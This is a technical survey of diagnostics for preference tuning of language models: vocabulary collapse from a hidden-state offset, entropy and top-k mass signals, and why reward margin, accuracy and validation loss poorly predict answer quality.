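- *Removing it.* They subtracted half of $W\bar b$ from a collapsed model's scores. The share of degenerate answers to 60 prompts fell from 100 percent to zero.
- *Hiding it from the loss.* During training, they subtracted the offset from the hidden states before computing the loss on rejected responses, so that pointing the offset at one token no longer lowered the loss. No well formed in the Llama-2 driving run.

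The transplant is the most convincing of these tests because the base model had no other damage. When Li and colleagues removed only the part of the offset that pointed at the well token and transplanted the rest, the model collapsed onto a different token. Blocking only the token a model repeats would therefore not fix the problem.

The offset doesn't explain all the damage. On UltraFeedback, a model trained with the offset hidden from the loss still got lower reward-model scores than the base model on 80 percent of prompts. In some OLMo runs at six times the budget, penalties on the offset limited it, but the remainder $r_t$ raised a well token instead.

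### The threshold for a well

Suppose the starting model scores its top token 20 nats above some unlikely token. The offset can make the unlikely token the top prediction only if it raises that token's score by more than 20 nats relative to the other's. Li and colleagues call the ratio of the two figures the dose:

$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{offset's lift of the well token over the top token}}{\text{starting model's preference for the top token}}.$$

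At a lift of 15 nats, the dose is 0.75 and the unlikely token still has less than 1 percent of the top token's probability. At a lift of 25 nats, the dose is 1.25 and the once-unlikely token is about 150 times as likely as the former top token. The lift can therefore grow for a long time with little visible effect on the model's answers before they change quickly. In the runs that Li and colleagues tracked, a well token went from leading at under 10 percent of positions to leading at most of them within 100 to 300 steps.

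They checked the threshold on 510 snapshots from collapsing and healthy runs. In no snapshot with a median dose below one was the well token the top prediction at a majority of positions. But a dose above one doesn't guarantee a well. In Llama-3.2-3B, the dose reached 2.75 for the common word piece "e", which became the top prediction at only 29 percent of positions.

This mechanism differs from squeezing, which favors tokens that are already likely. The well tokens typically started 17 to 39 nats below the top prediction, and even a 17-nat gap makes a token about 24 million times less likely than the top prediction. Many were rare fragments whose unusually long output vectors make them easier for the offset to lift. A list of rare tokens would miss some cases, such as Llama-2's collapse onto the ordinary token "Conf" when trained on UltraFeedback. Ren and Sutherland's analysis of squeezing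 fixes the hidden state and trains the output vectors, while in *ECHO* the shift in the hidden state accounts for nearly all of the effect.

### How hard each loss pushes

Li and colleagues attribute the differences between losses to their demand, the gap per token at which a loss practically stops pushing the two responses apart. They put this point where beta times the gap reaches 5, because the weight on the pair has then fallen to about 1 percent of its starting value. The per-token ranking loss has a beta of 0.12, so its demand is 5/0.12, or about 42 nats per token. SimPO's target margin of 1 raises the 5 to 6, and dividing by its beta of 2.5 gives 2.4 nats. DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole response, which averages 182 tokens in this dataset, so with a beta of 0.1 its demand is 5/(0.1 × 182), or about 0.3 nats.

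On UltraFeedback, the median log-probability gap between the starting model's top token and the eventual well token, the one that later absorbs the lost probability, was 17.5 nats. The per-token loss keeps pushing far beyond that gap, while SimPO and DPO stop far short of it. The table compares outcomes after training on UltraFeedback pairs. Except where noted, each run trains an adapter on the base model Llama-2-7B.

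| Loss | Budget | Offset norm | Dose | Lost probability taken by one token | Degenerate samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 1× | 84 | 1.92 | 97% | 99% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 3× | 91 | 4.53 | 89% | 99% |
| SimPO | 1× | 114 | 0.29 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| SimPO | 3× | 82 | 0.53 | 9% | 28% |
| SimPO, all parameters | 3× | 85 | 1.29 | 27% | 80% |
| SimPO, all parameters, Llama-3.1-8B | 3× | 101 | 1.30 | 45% | 86% |
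| SimPO, all parameters, Llama-3-8B after SFT | 3× | 77 | 0.19 | 2.7% | 0% |
| DPO | 1× | 14 | 0.08 | 4% | 3% |
| DPO | 3× | 44 | 0.12 | 4% | 1% |

Ordinary DPO did not form a well even at three times the budget (nine passes over the data). SimPO did collapse at that budget when training started from a base model and updated all its parameters, although no single token received more than half of the lost probability. When SimPO started from an SFT model, as it normally does, no well formed. Its answers still got worse at the larger budget, as the lost probability spread thinly over many tokens. Li and colleagues call this diffuse degradation.

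The norm alone is a poor warning sign. The SimPO run with the longest offset, a norm of 114, produced almost no degenerate samples by this count, while the same model degenerated under the per-token loss with a norm of 84. Norms also vary widely between models. On the driving lists, Mistral-7B collapsed with a norm of 300 and OLMo-2-7B with a norm of 88.

Demand is an incomplete explanation too. SimPO's dose passed one even though its demand was far below 17.5 nats. DPO's dose stayed below one when Li and colleagues trained it with betas as low as 0.0003, which raises its demand to about 90 nats. Averaging over tokens seems to have some further effect that demand doesn't account for.

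Turning on the averaging setting in NVIDIA's DPO code while leaving beta at 0.1 raises the demand from about 0.3 to 50 nats per token. The resulting loss closely resembles the per-token loss with a reference model, and training with that loss collapsed at every budget tested.

### How early the offset gives a warning

Li and colleagues saved snapshots every 50 steps for nine of the models that collapsed. In seven of them, the eventual well token ranked among the eight largest entries of $W\bar b$ before it took over, in one case 1,200 steps before. The longest runs lasted about 3,000 steps, so this warning could come early enough to stop training or keep an earlier checkpoint.

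Li and colleagues read this signal only from completed runs, when they already knew which token to look for. Even a healthy run always has eight tokens in the top eight, so a token's presence there can't serve as an alarm by itself. They don't report how often a token rises into the top eight and then does no harm.

The dose is a better candidate for an alarm. It rose above 1 before the takeover in all nine models, and it stayed below 0.2 in three healthy runs whose loss, like DPO's, summed log-probabilities. An engineer could compute it during training for each of the eight leading tokens by running the current and starting models on about 80 responses, without generating text. It would have given a false alarm on Llama-3.2-3B, and with so few healthy runs the false-alarm rate is unknown.

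Li and colleagues correctly predicted one collapse. In two runs that trained all parameters of Llama-2, a well had formed when the learning rates of all steps so far added up to about 0.00017. From this they predicted that a third run would collapse between steps 200 and 300, and it did so at step 250. The timing can therefore be regular within one recipe, but the prediction relied on two earlier runs that had failed.

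### Measuring repetition in sampled text

The usual measure counts n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive tokens. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) defines it as

$$\text{seq-rep-}n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}.$$

The score is zero if no n-gram occurs twice and approaches one as the text becomes a loop. If each word is one token, "thank you for using me and thank you for using me" has eight 4-grams, six of them distinct, so it scores 0.25.

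The same paper gives a measure that needs no sampling, the share of positions in existing text where the model's top prediction already occurs among the previous $\ell$ tokens. A trainer can compute it while scoring held-out responses. Ordinary text reuses many words, so only a rise above the starting model's value is informative.

Sampled text also needs a baseline. Li and colleagues found that the original Llama-2-7B, before any preference tuning, repeated itself on 27 percent of prompts when it always picked its most likely token. Instruction-tuned models may repeat less, but an engineer should still compare each checkpoint with the starting model, using the same prompts and sampling settings.

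N-gram counts also miss several forms of collapse that Li and colleagues observed. A model can cycle through different forms of one word, so that few exact sequences repeat, though counting word stems catches this. It can also produce a file path that keeps changing. A well can also appear only after the answer should have ended. In one Llama-2 run with an SFT term in the loss, a single token had gained 71 percent of the lost probability, but only 2 percent of samples were degenerate.

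Scoring samples by their likelihood under the starting model catches some failures that n-gram counts miss, such as strings of unrelated words, which are very unlikely. But n-gram counts are still needed to catch repetition. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) added copies of the last four tokens to the ends of human-written texts and found that several likelihood-based metrics gave better scores to the repetitive versions. A model stuck in a loop can therefore score better than one that writes normally.

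## What do entropy and top-k probability mass show?

Entropy and top-k mass describe how a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. They can show that its predictions are becoming too narrow or too scattered, which the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses don't reveal. But successful DPO runs also change both measures, so no single value of either one indicates damage.

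### Entropy, top-k mass and top-k entropy

At one position in a text, let $p_i$ be the probability of the $i$-th most likely next token, and let $V$ be the size of the vocabulary. Then

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{V} p_i\log p_i, \qquad M_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i, \qquad H_k = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_i}{M_k}\log\frac{p_i}{M_k}.$$

The full entropy $H$ is zero when one token has all the probability and $\log V$ when all tokens are equally likely. The top-k mass $M_k$ is the total probability of the $k$ most probable tokens. The top-k entropy $H_k$ measures how evenly those tokens share that mass, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. Trainers average each quantity over many positions.

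The table uses a vocabulary of 13 tokens and a $k$ of 3. The starting distribution either sharpens or flattens.

| | Start | Sharpened | Flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Token B | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Token C | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Each of ten others | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.045 |
| Full entropy (nats) | 1.44 | 0.47 | 2.33 |
| Top-3 mass | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Top-3 entropy (nats) | 0.98 | 0.34 | 1.10 |
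| Top-3 entropy without rescaling | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.93 |

The exponential of the full entropy is the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy: 4.2 at the start, 1.6 after sharpening and 10.2 after flattening. When the distribution flattens, top-3 mass falls clearly, but top-3 entropy rises only slightly because it leaves out the ten tokens that gained probability.

The last row adds up $-p_i\log p_i$ for the leading tokens without rescaling their probabilities. This sum falls in both cases, so a flattening distribution looks like one that is sharpening slightly.

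Engineers can't copy an entropy threshold from the curves in the main study of these signals, because it's unclear which version of entropy Shi and colleagues used. They give the maximum as 1, but their formula uses base-2 logarithms over the ten most likely tokens, without rescaling, so ten equally likely tokens would have an entropy of 3.32. A maximum of 1 would require base-10 logarithms or dividing by 3.32.

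The direction of their curves is more dependable. Without rescaling, the sum equals $M_k(H_k-\log M_k)$, so the rescaled and unrescaled versions rise and fall together when the mass is steady. Shi and colleagues saw no drop in top-10 mass in three supplementary sets of runs, so lost mass is unlikely to explain the falling entropy in those runs.

### Dataset answers and the model's own answers

All these quantities depend on the text that precedes each position. The simplest text to use is the dataset's fixed answers, which the trainer already scores. Since those answers never change, any change in the curve comes from the model. But a model can make sensible predictions in the middle of a dataset answer and still get stuck repeating itself when it continues its own text.

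Measuring on the model's own samples covers the text that users will see, but the samples change from one checkpoint to the next, and their length affects the average entropy. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, sampled 50 answers per prompt and computed the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token. It usually fell as an answer went on, in both base and tuned models, even when the prompt was random characters. A model that starts to write longer answers can therefore show lower average entropy without becoming more certain at any given position. Comparing checkpoints over the same positions, such as the first 100 tokens, avoids this problem.

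In a long answer, the average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens is close to the average entropy, so the trainer can estimate entropy without summing over the whole vocabulary.

Shi and colleagues describe the entropy they report as a property of the model's outputs, but they explain its changes in terms of tokens in the chosen responses. They don't make clear which text they measured it on, so anyone trying to reproduce their result should log entropy on both.

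### Two signs of over-optimization

In Shi and colleagues' DPO and IPO runs, top-10 entropy rose at first and then fell. They attribute this to the falling probability of the chosen responses. Suppose a token from a chosen response has a probability of 0.8 and another token has 0.2, which gives an entropy of 0.50 nats. As the chosen token loses probability, entropy rises until it peaks at 0.69 nats, when both tokens have a probability of 0.5. If the chosen token's probability keeps falling to 0.2, the other token's rises to 0.8 and entropy returns to 0.50 nats.

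Entropy is the same in both states even though the model now favors a different token, so the entropy level can't distinguish them. If entropy and the chosen log-probability fall together, that is more informative, because it suggests that other tokens have overtaken the chosen ones.

The variety of word sequences across the model's answers kept increasing after entropy had reversed direction. Shi and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model still writes varied text but uses more and more irrelevant tokens. An engineer tracking only the number of distinct phrases would have seen what looked like continued improvement.

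In the hinge-loss runs, by contrast, top-10 entropy kept rising while top-10 probability mass fell, so the models became more likely to sample tokens outside the top ten. Quality could decline here too. Shi and colleagues warn that such flat distributions can make a model switch languages mid-answer.

The evidence is weaker for top-10 mass as a signal than for entropy. The mass did not fall in the supplementary runs, which included hinge-loss training of both the 7- and 35-billion-parameter models on a second dataset.

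The chosen and rejected responses can also lose probability while top-10 mass stays high, if the probability moves to other tokens in the top ten. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of the two responses and found that it gradually declined under DPO.

### Warning or simultaneous sign

Under DPO and IPO, the turn in entropy often coincided with the peak in win probability, so it is a sign that quality has stopped improving rather than a forecast. The two measures also moved together in other runs from the same study. In the DPO and IPO runs of the 35-billion-parameter model with the worst declines, entropy and win probability dropped together after 500 steps. In some runs of the smaller model, entropy later rose again and win probability recovered.

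An engineer would also recognize the turn only after it happened. Shi and colleagues checked their runs every 50 steps. To rule out noise, an engineer could wait for three lower readings in a row, which would take 150 steps, or about 8 percent of their UltraFeedback epoch. The delay may do little harm, since the curves Rafailov and colleagues fitted are flat near the peak.

On fixed answers, entropy needs neither generation nor a judge, so a turn can still help an engineer choose which checkpoints to test.

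Shi and colleagues call both signals strong predictors of declining performance, but they don't count how often entropy reversed direction without a loss of quality, or how often quality fell without a reversal. They suggest stopping a run when entropy drops below a threshold but don't propose a value. They also note that some tasks, such as picking a random number, need a broad distribution.

### Entropy also falls in successful runs

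Low entropy is common in models that work well. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured rescaled top-10 entropy on the answers of Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral 7B. The entropy was 1.18 nats for the base model, 1.06 after SFT and 0.78 after DPO. Yang and colleagues found that DPO lowered the branching factor on a story-writing task by 20.5 percent in OLMo-2 7B and 25.6 percent in OLMo-2 13B.

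These results are consistent with the early rise in entropy that Shi and colleagues saw. The results compare finished models with earlier stages, so entropy may have risen and fallen in between. The studies also started from different models and measured different text.

Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, lowered entropy on purpose. They started from the identity

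$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -H(\pi) + H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the reference model gives to the trained model's answers. The usual KL penalty therefore rewards entropy. Omura and colleagues multiplied the entropy term by a factor $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 1, the method is ordinary DPO, and smaller values favor sharper distributions. They tested Mistral 7B on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval), broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) and following precise instructions (IFEval).

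| $\alpha$ | Entropy | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 1.32 | 26.4 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 59.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 32.3 | 60.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 31.9 | 59.9 |

With $\alpha$ at 0.9, all four scores were higher than with DPO, though the GSM8K gain was about the size of the variation between runs. With $\alpha$ at 0.8, entropy was 26 percent lower than with DPO, and only the programming score was worse. An alarm set 20 percent below the entropy of a normal DPO run would have stopped the 0.8 run, even though its model was about as good as the DPO model.

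The expected fall also depends on the data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that went through the same training stages with different data. It measured diversity by how much 16 sampled answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. DPO removed 4 percent of the base model's diversity in the reasoning version and 23 percent in the instruction-following version. SFT had already removed 62 percent in the reasoning version and 38 percent in the other, so DPO had less left to remove in the reasoning version.

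Token entropy also doesn't measure diversity of meaning. Karouzos and colleagues found that the variety of wording held steady or rose while the answers converged in meaning. On story prompts, both finished models were about 63 percent less diverse in meaning than the base model, yet a judge preferred their stories in more than 97 percent of comparisons.

Some of the narrowing is avoidable. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method that selects preference pairs for diversity as well as quality. The method produced nearly twice as many unique words as DPO with the same reward-model score. Low diversity can therefore be a reason to change the data even if the answers are good.

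### Probability on the starting model's likely tokens

Top-10 mass as defined above uses the current model's ten most likely tokens, which can change during training. Li and colleagues instead used the ten tokens that were most likely under the starting model at each position. They added up all the probability that tokens lost during training and computed the share that went to those ten. If tokens lose a total of 0.40 at some position and 0.30 of it goes to the starting model's top ten, the share is 75 percent.

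Across 17 runs of Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback, this share correlated with the win rate over the base model at +0.74 when the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scored the answers and +0.87 when ArmoRM did. Each run produced one answer to each of 300 held-out prompts. Li and colleagues describe the quantity in their text as the mass remaining on the ten tokens, but in their results table they define it as the share of lost probability that goes to those tokens.

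Most of the correlation comes from a gap between two groups of runs. In five runs, including all three with DPO, the share was between 74 and 80 percent and the Skywork win rate was between 64 and 68 percent. In ten others, the share was below 20 percent and the win rate was at most 26 percent. Within those ten, the share has almost no correlation with the Skywork win rate and a moderate correlation, about 0.5, with the ArmoRM win rate. The share therefore separates good runs from bad ones but doesn't reliably show how bad a run is.

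It may still work within a single recipe. Li and colleagues trained SimPO from an SFT version of Llama-3-8B. At the usual budget, the share was 67 percent and the Skywork win rate over the SFT model was 63 percent. At three times that budget, the share was 46 percent and the win rate was 34 percent. All four figures come from finished runs, so they don't show whether the share drops before quality does.

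The measurement only requires the two models to score a fixed set of responses. But it can miss squeezing, which moves probability to tokens that were already likely, so a model whose predictions are becoming too peaked can still get a high share.

### Diffuse degradation

Diffuse degradation, in which lost probability spreads thinly over many tokens, can ruin a model's answers without making them repetitive. After Li and colleagues trained the base Llama-2-7B model with SimPO, its answers turned into strings of unrelated words. The repetition count flagged only 0.7 percent of them, but Skywork-Reward-V2 scored the original base model's answer higher on 93 percent of prompts.

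Scoring the samples with the starting model revealed the damage. Samples from the SimPO models had an average negative log-probability of 3.1 to 4.3 nats per token. Adding only SimPO's common-mode offset to the base model produced samples that averaged about 0.6 nats, roughly the same as samples from the unmodified base model. The offset alone therefore did not explain the damage.

In the SimPO runs that started from an SFT model, a repetition count missed the degeneration completely. Tripling the usual budget lowered the win rate from 63 to 34 percent, yet the share of samples counted as degenerate fell from 1.3 percent to zero. The samples' average negative log-probability under the SFT model rose from 1.35 to 3.86 nats per token, which means that the typical probability that model gave a sampled token fell from about 26 percent to 2 percent.

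The identity from Omura and colleagues explains what the cost measures. Rearranged, it is

$$\text{cost under the starting model} = H(\pi) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

In the 13-token example, reverse KL is 0.37 nats after sharpening and 0.46 after flattening, so it hardly distinguishes the two. The average negative log-probability under the base model starts at 1.44 nats, falls to 0.84 after sharpening and rises to 2.78 after flattening. An unusually low value can therefore be a warning too. In the runs where Li and colleagues saw collapse onto one token, this value was low for the samples.

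High cross-entropy doesn't prove that entropy has risen. Cross-entropy is the sum of entropy and KL divergence, so it can be just as high when a model concentrates its probability on strange words, which gives low entropy but a large KL. Li and colleagues did not report entropy for the SimPO runs, so measuring cross-entropy directly is safer than inferring diffuse degradation from an entropy curve.

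### Why one threshold fails

The two quantities move in different directions depending on where the probability goes.

| Change in the model's predictions | Entropy | Its own top-10 mass |
|---|---|---|
| Squeezing towards the most likely tokens | Falls | Rises |
| A vocabulary well on a once-unlikely token | Rises as the token catches up, then falls | High once the token dominates |
| Probability spreads over many tokens | Rises | Falls |
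| One confident answer replaces another | Rises during the switch, then returns | Little lasting change |

An entropy alarm needs both a lower and an upper limit to catch a model stuck on one token as well as probability that spreads over many tokens. Even with both limits, it can miss the case in the last row of the table, where a model switches from a confident refusal to equally confident compliance. Entropy can end where it began because it doesn't depend on which token has the probability.

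Averaging can hide damage as well. If half the positions sharpen and half flatten as in the 13-token example, the average entropy is 1.40 nats, almost the same as the 1.44 at the start. Logging entropy for the lowest and highest few percent of positions, along with the average, would show both changes.

Thresholds from online reinforcement learning don't solve this problem, because in that setting the model trains on answers it has just generated, so low entropy limits the range of answers it can learn from. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that entropy and the variety of phrases fell together in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a rank correlation of 0.89. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) links much of the decline in entropy to rewarding tokens to which the model already assigns high probability.

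*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) proposes an alarm at an entropy of 0.18 nats for models about to start RLVR. The researchers set that value using a single family of Qwen models. They claim only that lower starting entropy predicts worse results, not that the cutoff applies elsewhere. In offline tuning, the model trains on the same pairs however narrow its own answers become, so even the link between starting entropy and results needs a separate test.

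## Do reward margin, preference accuracy and validation loss predict quality?

In most experiments, reward margin, preference accuracy and validation loss don't predict quality. Runs with a wider margin, higher accuracy or lower loss often produce text that is no better than that of other runs, and sometimes much worse. These metrics are still useful for finding faulty labels, broken data and runs that have failed to learn.

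### Why engineers watch them

The trainer computes reward margin, preference accuracy and validation loss without generating any text, and each has an obvious good direction, so it is easy to treat them as signs of quality. Experience from earlier training stages encourages this too, since Rafailov and colleagues note that in pretraining and instruction tuning, a lower loss generally goes with a better model. Some pipelines even use these metrics to choose checkpoints. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, keeps the checkpoint with the largest share of positive margins on held-out pairs and uses the average margin as a late tie-break.

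But all three figures depend only on how the model's probabilities for two existing answers have changed relative to each other, while a win rate depends on what the model writes. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: a good one (the chosen response), a mediocre one (the rejected response) and a bad one that is not in the data. The table compares two tuned models at a beta of 1. The win rate is against the reference model's answers, with ties counted as half.

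| | Reference | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the good answer | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Probability of the mediocre answer | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Probability of the bad answer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Reward margin | 0 | 1.25 | 2.20 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Win rate | 50% | 61% | 12% |

Both models rank the pair correctly, so both have perfect preference accuracy. Model Y has the wider margin and the lower loss, yet it writes the bad answer nine times out of ten. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows the same mismatch by plotting win rate against DPO loss for many possible models under a known preference rule. In some pairs of models, the model with the lower loss also has the lower win rate.

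### Accuracy and loss against win rate

Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between preference accuracy and GPT-4 win rate in their Pythia summarization runs with DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both fitted the preference pairs better and wrote better summaries. Among IPO models of the same size, accuracy did not predict which one wrote better summaries. Training loss was no more informative than accuracy.

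In DPO runs by Barla and colleagues, higher held-out loss even went with higher win rates, so stopping at the lowest loss would have selected a worse checkpoint. Rafailov and colleagues measured win rates at several points within one epoch, and an engineer can do the same by generating and judging some answers. Barla and colleagues therefore go too far when they rule out early stopping on the grounds that nobody can monitor the win rate during training.

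Held-out loss can rise while a run is still improving, partly because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose 90 of 100 held-out pairs have a margin of 2 and the other ten have a margin of −8. The loss is about 0.13 per pair in the first group and about 8 in the second, so the average is 0.91, above the 0.69 at the start of training, even though accuracy is 90 percent. As training scales up every margin, the few wrong pairs can dominate the average.

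The mismatch also occurs with supervised losses. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared held-out loss with task accuracy in three supervised runs. The loss was lowest near step 600 in all three, but two of the models did best on the tasks at step 1,396. The project chose checkpoints for its DPO runs by task accuracy.

Rising accuracy is some evidence that a run is working, but only early in the run. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) followed a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model through one epoch of DPO and measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response the higher probability. Unlike preference accuracy, this measure does not involve a comparison with the reference model. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model's weights were still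 close to their starting values. The relation weakened as the weights moved further away, which is where over-optimization occurs.

### Higher accuracy with worse answers

Li and colleagues found that, in the 17 Llama-2-7B runs described earlier, those with higher ranking accuracy on held-out pairs tended to have lower win rates over the base model. The rank correlation was −0.78 when Skywork-Reward-V2 scored the answers and −0.79 when ArmoRM did. Rank correlation ranges from 1, when two measures put the runs in the same order, to −1, when they put them in opposite orders.

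The mix of runs explains much of this result. All 17 started from the base model, without the usual supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Only three used DPO, five used SimPO, and four used the per-token ranking loss that makes models collapse onto one token. The other five used ranking losses with an added SFT term, controls on the common-mode offset, or both.

| Runs | Ranking accuracy | Skywork win rate |
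|---|---|---|
| DPO (3) | 0.63–0.64 | 66–68% |
| Ranking loss with a full-strength SFT term (2) | 0.63 | 64–65% |
| Ranking loss with a weak SFT term and offset controls (1) | 0.66 | 52% |
| Ranking loss with offset controls only (2) | 0.68–0.69 | 17–20% |
| Per-token ranking loss (4) | 0.68–0.71 | 17–26% |
| SimPO (5) | 0.67–0.76 | 6–10% |

The more aggressive losses ended with higher accuracy and worse answers than the gentler ones. Among the 11 runs with an accuracy of at least 0.67, the rank correlation with the Skywork win rate is only about −0.3. The headline figure is therefore better evidence about the choice of loss than about what a small rise in accuracy means within a DPO run. Tripling the DPO budget raised accuracy from 0.63 to 0.64 and lowered the win rate from 68 to 66 percent, but both changes are too small to interpret.

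The SimPO runs that started from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B allow a cleaner comparison, because the loss, data and starting model were the same in both. Tripling the budget cut the win rate from 63 to 34 percent, yet ranking accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.75, having been 0.62 before preference tuning. An engineer who relied on accuracy would have kept the worse checkpoint.

### Seventy runs across five model sizes

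Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, ran the largest test of whether validation loss predicts quality. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, each run made one pass over about 259,000 preference pairs from the Olmo 3 project, in roughly 2,031 steps of 128 pairs.

The researchers trained every size on the same grid of nine settings, which combined learning rates of 1e-6, 2e-6 and 4e-6 with betas of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They added more settings where the best learning rate seemed to lie outside the grid, for 70 runs in all. They measured the final DPO loss on 1,300 held-out pairs and tested each model on eleven benchmarks. Four were chat benchmarks, on which another model judges the answers: Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and an Elo rating. The other seven are scored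 against fixed answers or rules: ARC-Challenge, GPQA, GSM8K, HellaSwag, PIQA, TruthfulQA and IFEval.

To combine benchmarks with different scales, they converted each score to standard deviations from the average at that model size and then averaged the results. They measured the cost of a bad choice as normalized regret:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{\text{best score} - \text{chosen score}}{\text{best score} - \text{worst score}}.$$

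Regret is 0 when the chosen setting is the best and 1 when it is the worst. Picking the run with the lowest validation loss gave a mean regret of 0.53 on all benchmarks, about halfway between the best and worst settings. Mean regret was 0.50 on the static benchmarks and 0.62 on the chat ones. For the smallest model, the run with the lowest loss had the worst setting on the chat benchmarks. Pooled across model sizes, the rank correlation between low loss and a high score was 0.14 for all benchmarks, 0.10 for static and 0.18 for chat.

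For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 Elo points, so the best would win about 84.5 percent of direct comparisons with the worst. DPO improved on the SFT model by 176 points, but the worst settings scored below the SFT model.

### Loss values at different betas

The loss depends on beta as well as on the model. At a beta of 0.001, even a 27-nat gap gives a loss of 0.680, barely below the starting value of 0.693.

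Kruzhilov found that this reversed the ranking of real runs. Among runs with different small betas, the one with a beta of 0.015 had learned least but had the lowest validation loss. When he recomputed the loss with beta fixed at 1 for all runs, that run had the highest. He proposes subtracting log 2 from the loss and dividing by beta, which leaves the best model unchanged but makes runs with different betas easier to tell apart. The corrected loss still doesn't measure quality, because it reflects only the gap on existing answers.

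To check whether beta explained their result, Mahadik and colleagues ranked the learning rates separately within each beta. They did the same for preference accuracy on the training pairs, which doesn't change if all the margins are multiplied by a constant. The table gives rank correlations with the final average over the eleven benchmarks. The last column uses the models' benchmark scores about 30 percent of the way through training.

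| Qwen3 size | Low loss, all settings | Low loss, fixed beta | Training accuracy, fixed beta | Benchmarks at step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −0.48 | −0.67 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 1.7B | 0.37 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 4B | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 0.85 |
| 8B | 0.12 | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.76 |
| 14B | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.63 |

Holding beta fixed made validation loss a better predictor of quality at 14 billion parameters but a worse one at 0.6 billion, so loss was still not a reliable signal. Preference accuracy ranked the settings almost perfectly for the two smallest models but not for the larger ones. An engineer who validated accuracy on a small, inexpensive model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the larger ones. These correlations are rough because each beta had only a few learning rates.

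Validation loss predicted quality better in an earlier search by the same team. For each model size, the team ran an automatic search over 20 combinations of learning rate and beta to minimize validation loss. Lower loss had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with scores on the static benchmarks but only 0.16 with scores on the chat benchmarks. At 4 billion parameters, the lowest-loss run ranked first of 19 on the static benchmarks and 16th on chat. The search covered much wider ranges than the main grid, so it may have included more plainly bad settings, which are easier to detect. It also started from differently trained SFT models, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

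### Which benchmarks to use instead

If the logged figures can't show which run is better, the obvious replacement is a benchmark. Mahadik and colleagues found that chat benchmarks ranked the settings much more consistently with one another than static benchmarks did. The average rank correlation between pairs of chat benchmarks was 0.47 to 0.84, depending on model size, compared with −0.10 to 0.27 for static benchmarks. When they repeated the experiment with UltraFeedback as the training data, agreement was again higher among chat benchmarks at every model size, though the difference was small at 8 billion parameters (0.57 against 0.53).

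Static benchmarks show low agreement with one another, so any one of them is a poor guide to the rest. This doesn't make them bad tests, because mathematics, common sense and truthfulness are different abilities, and one setting may help some and harm others. The static and chat benchmarks also favored different settings. At 8 billion parameters, the best learning rate for the static benchmarks was ten times the best one for chat.

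The chat benchmarks could agree because they share a judge. To test this, the team had Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B score the same answers. The two judges' overall rankings of the nine shared settings correlated at 0.90 or more for every model size except the smallest, 0.6 billion parameters, where the correlation was −0.27. The smallest models' answers may have been too similar for the judges to separate. The two judges could still share a bias, such as favoring longer answers.

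Averages can also hide an outlier. In matching experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, agreement among the four chat benchmarks was only 0.32, but it rose to 0.92 without AlpacaEval 2. AlpacaEval 2's ranking correlated negatively with those of the other three (−0.17 to −0.42). The researchers could not tell which ranking was right. They suspect the scoring method because, in their set-up, AlpacaEval's judge gives a one-token verdict without written reasoning.

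### Early checkpoints and borrowed settings

Benchmark scores early in a run predicted quality much better than the final loss did. The ranking of settings at step 600 was already similar to the final ranking, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.90. At 4 billion parameters, the setting that led at step 600 was also the best at the end.

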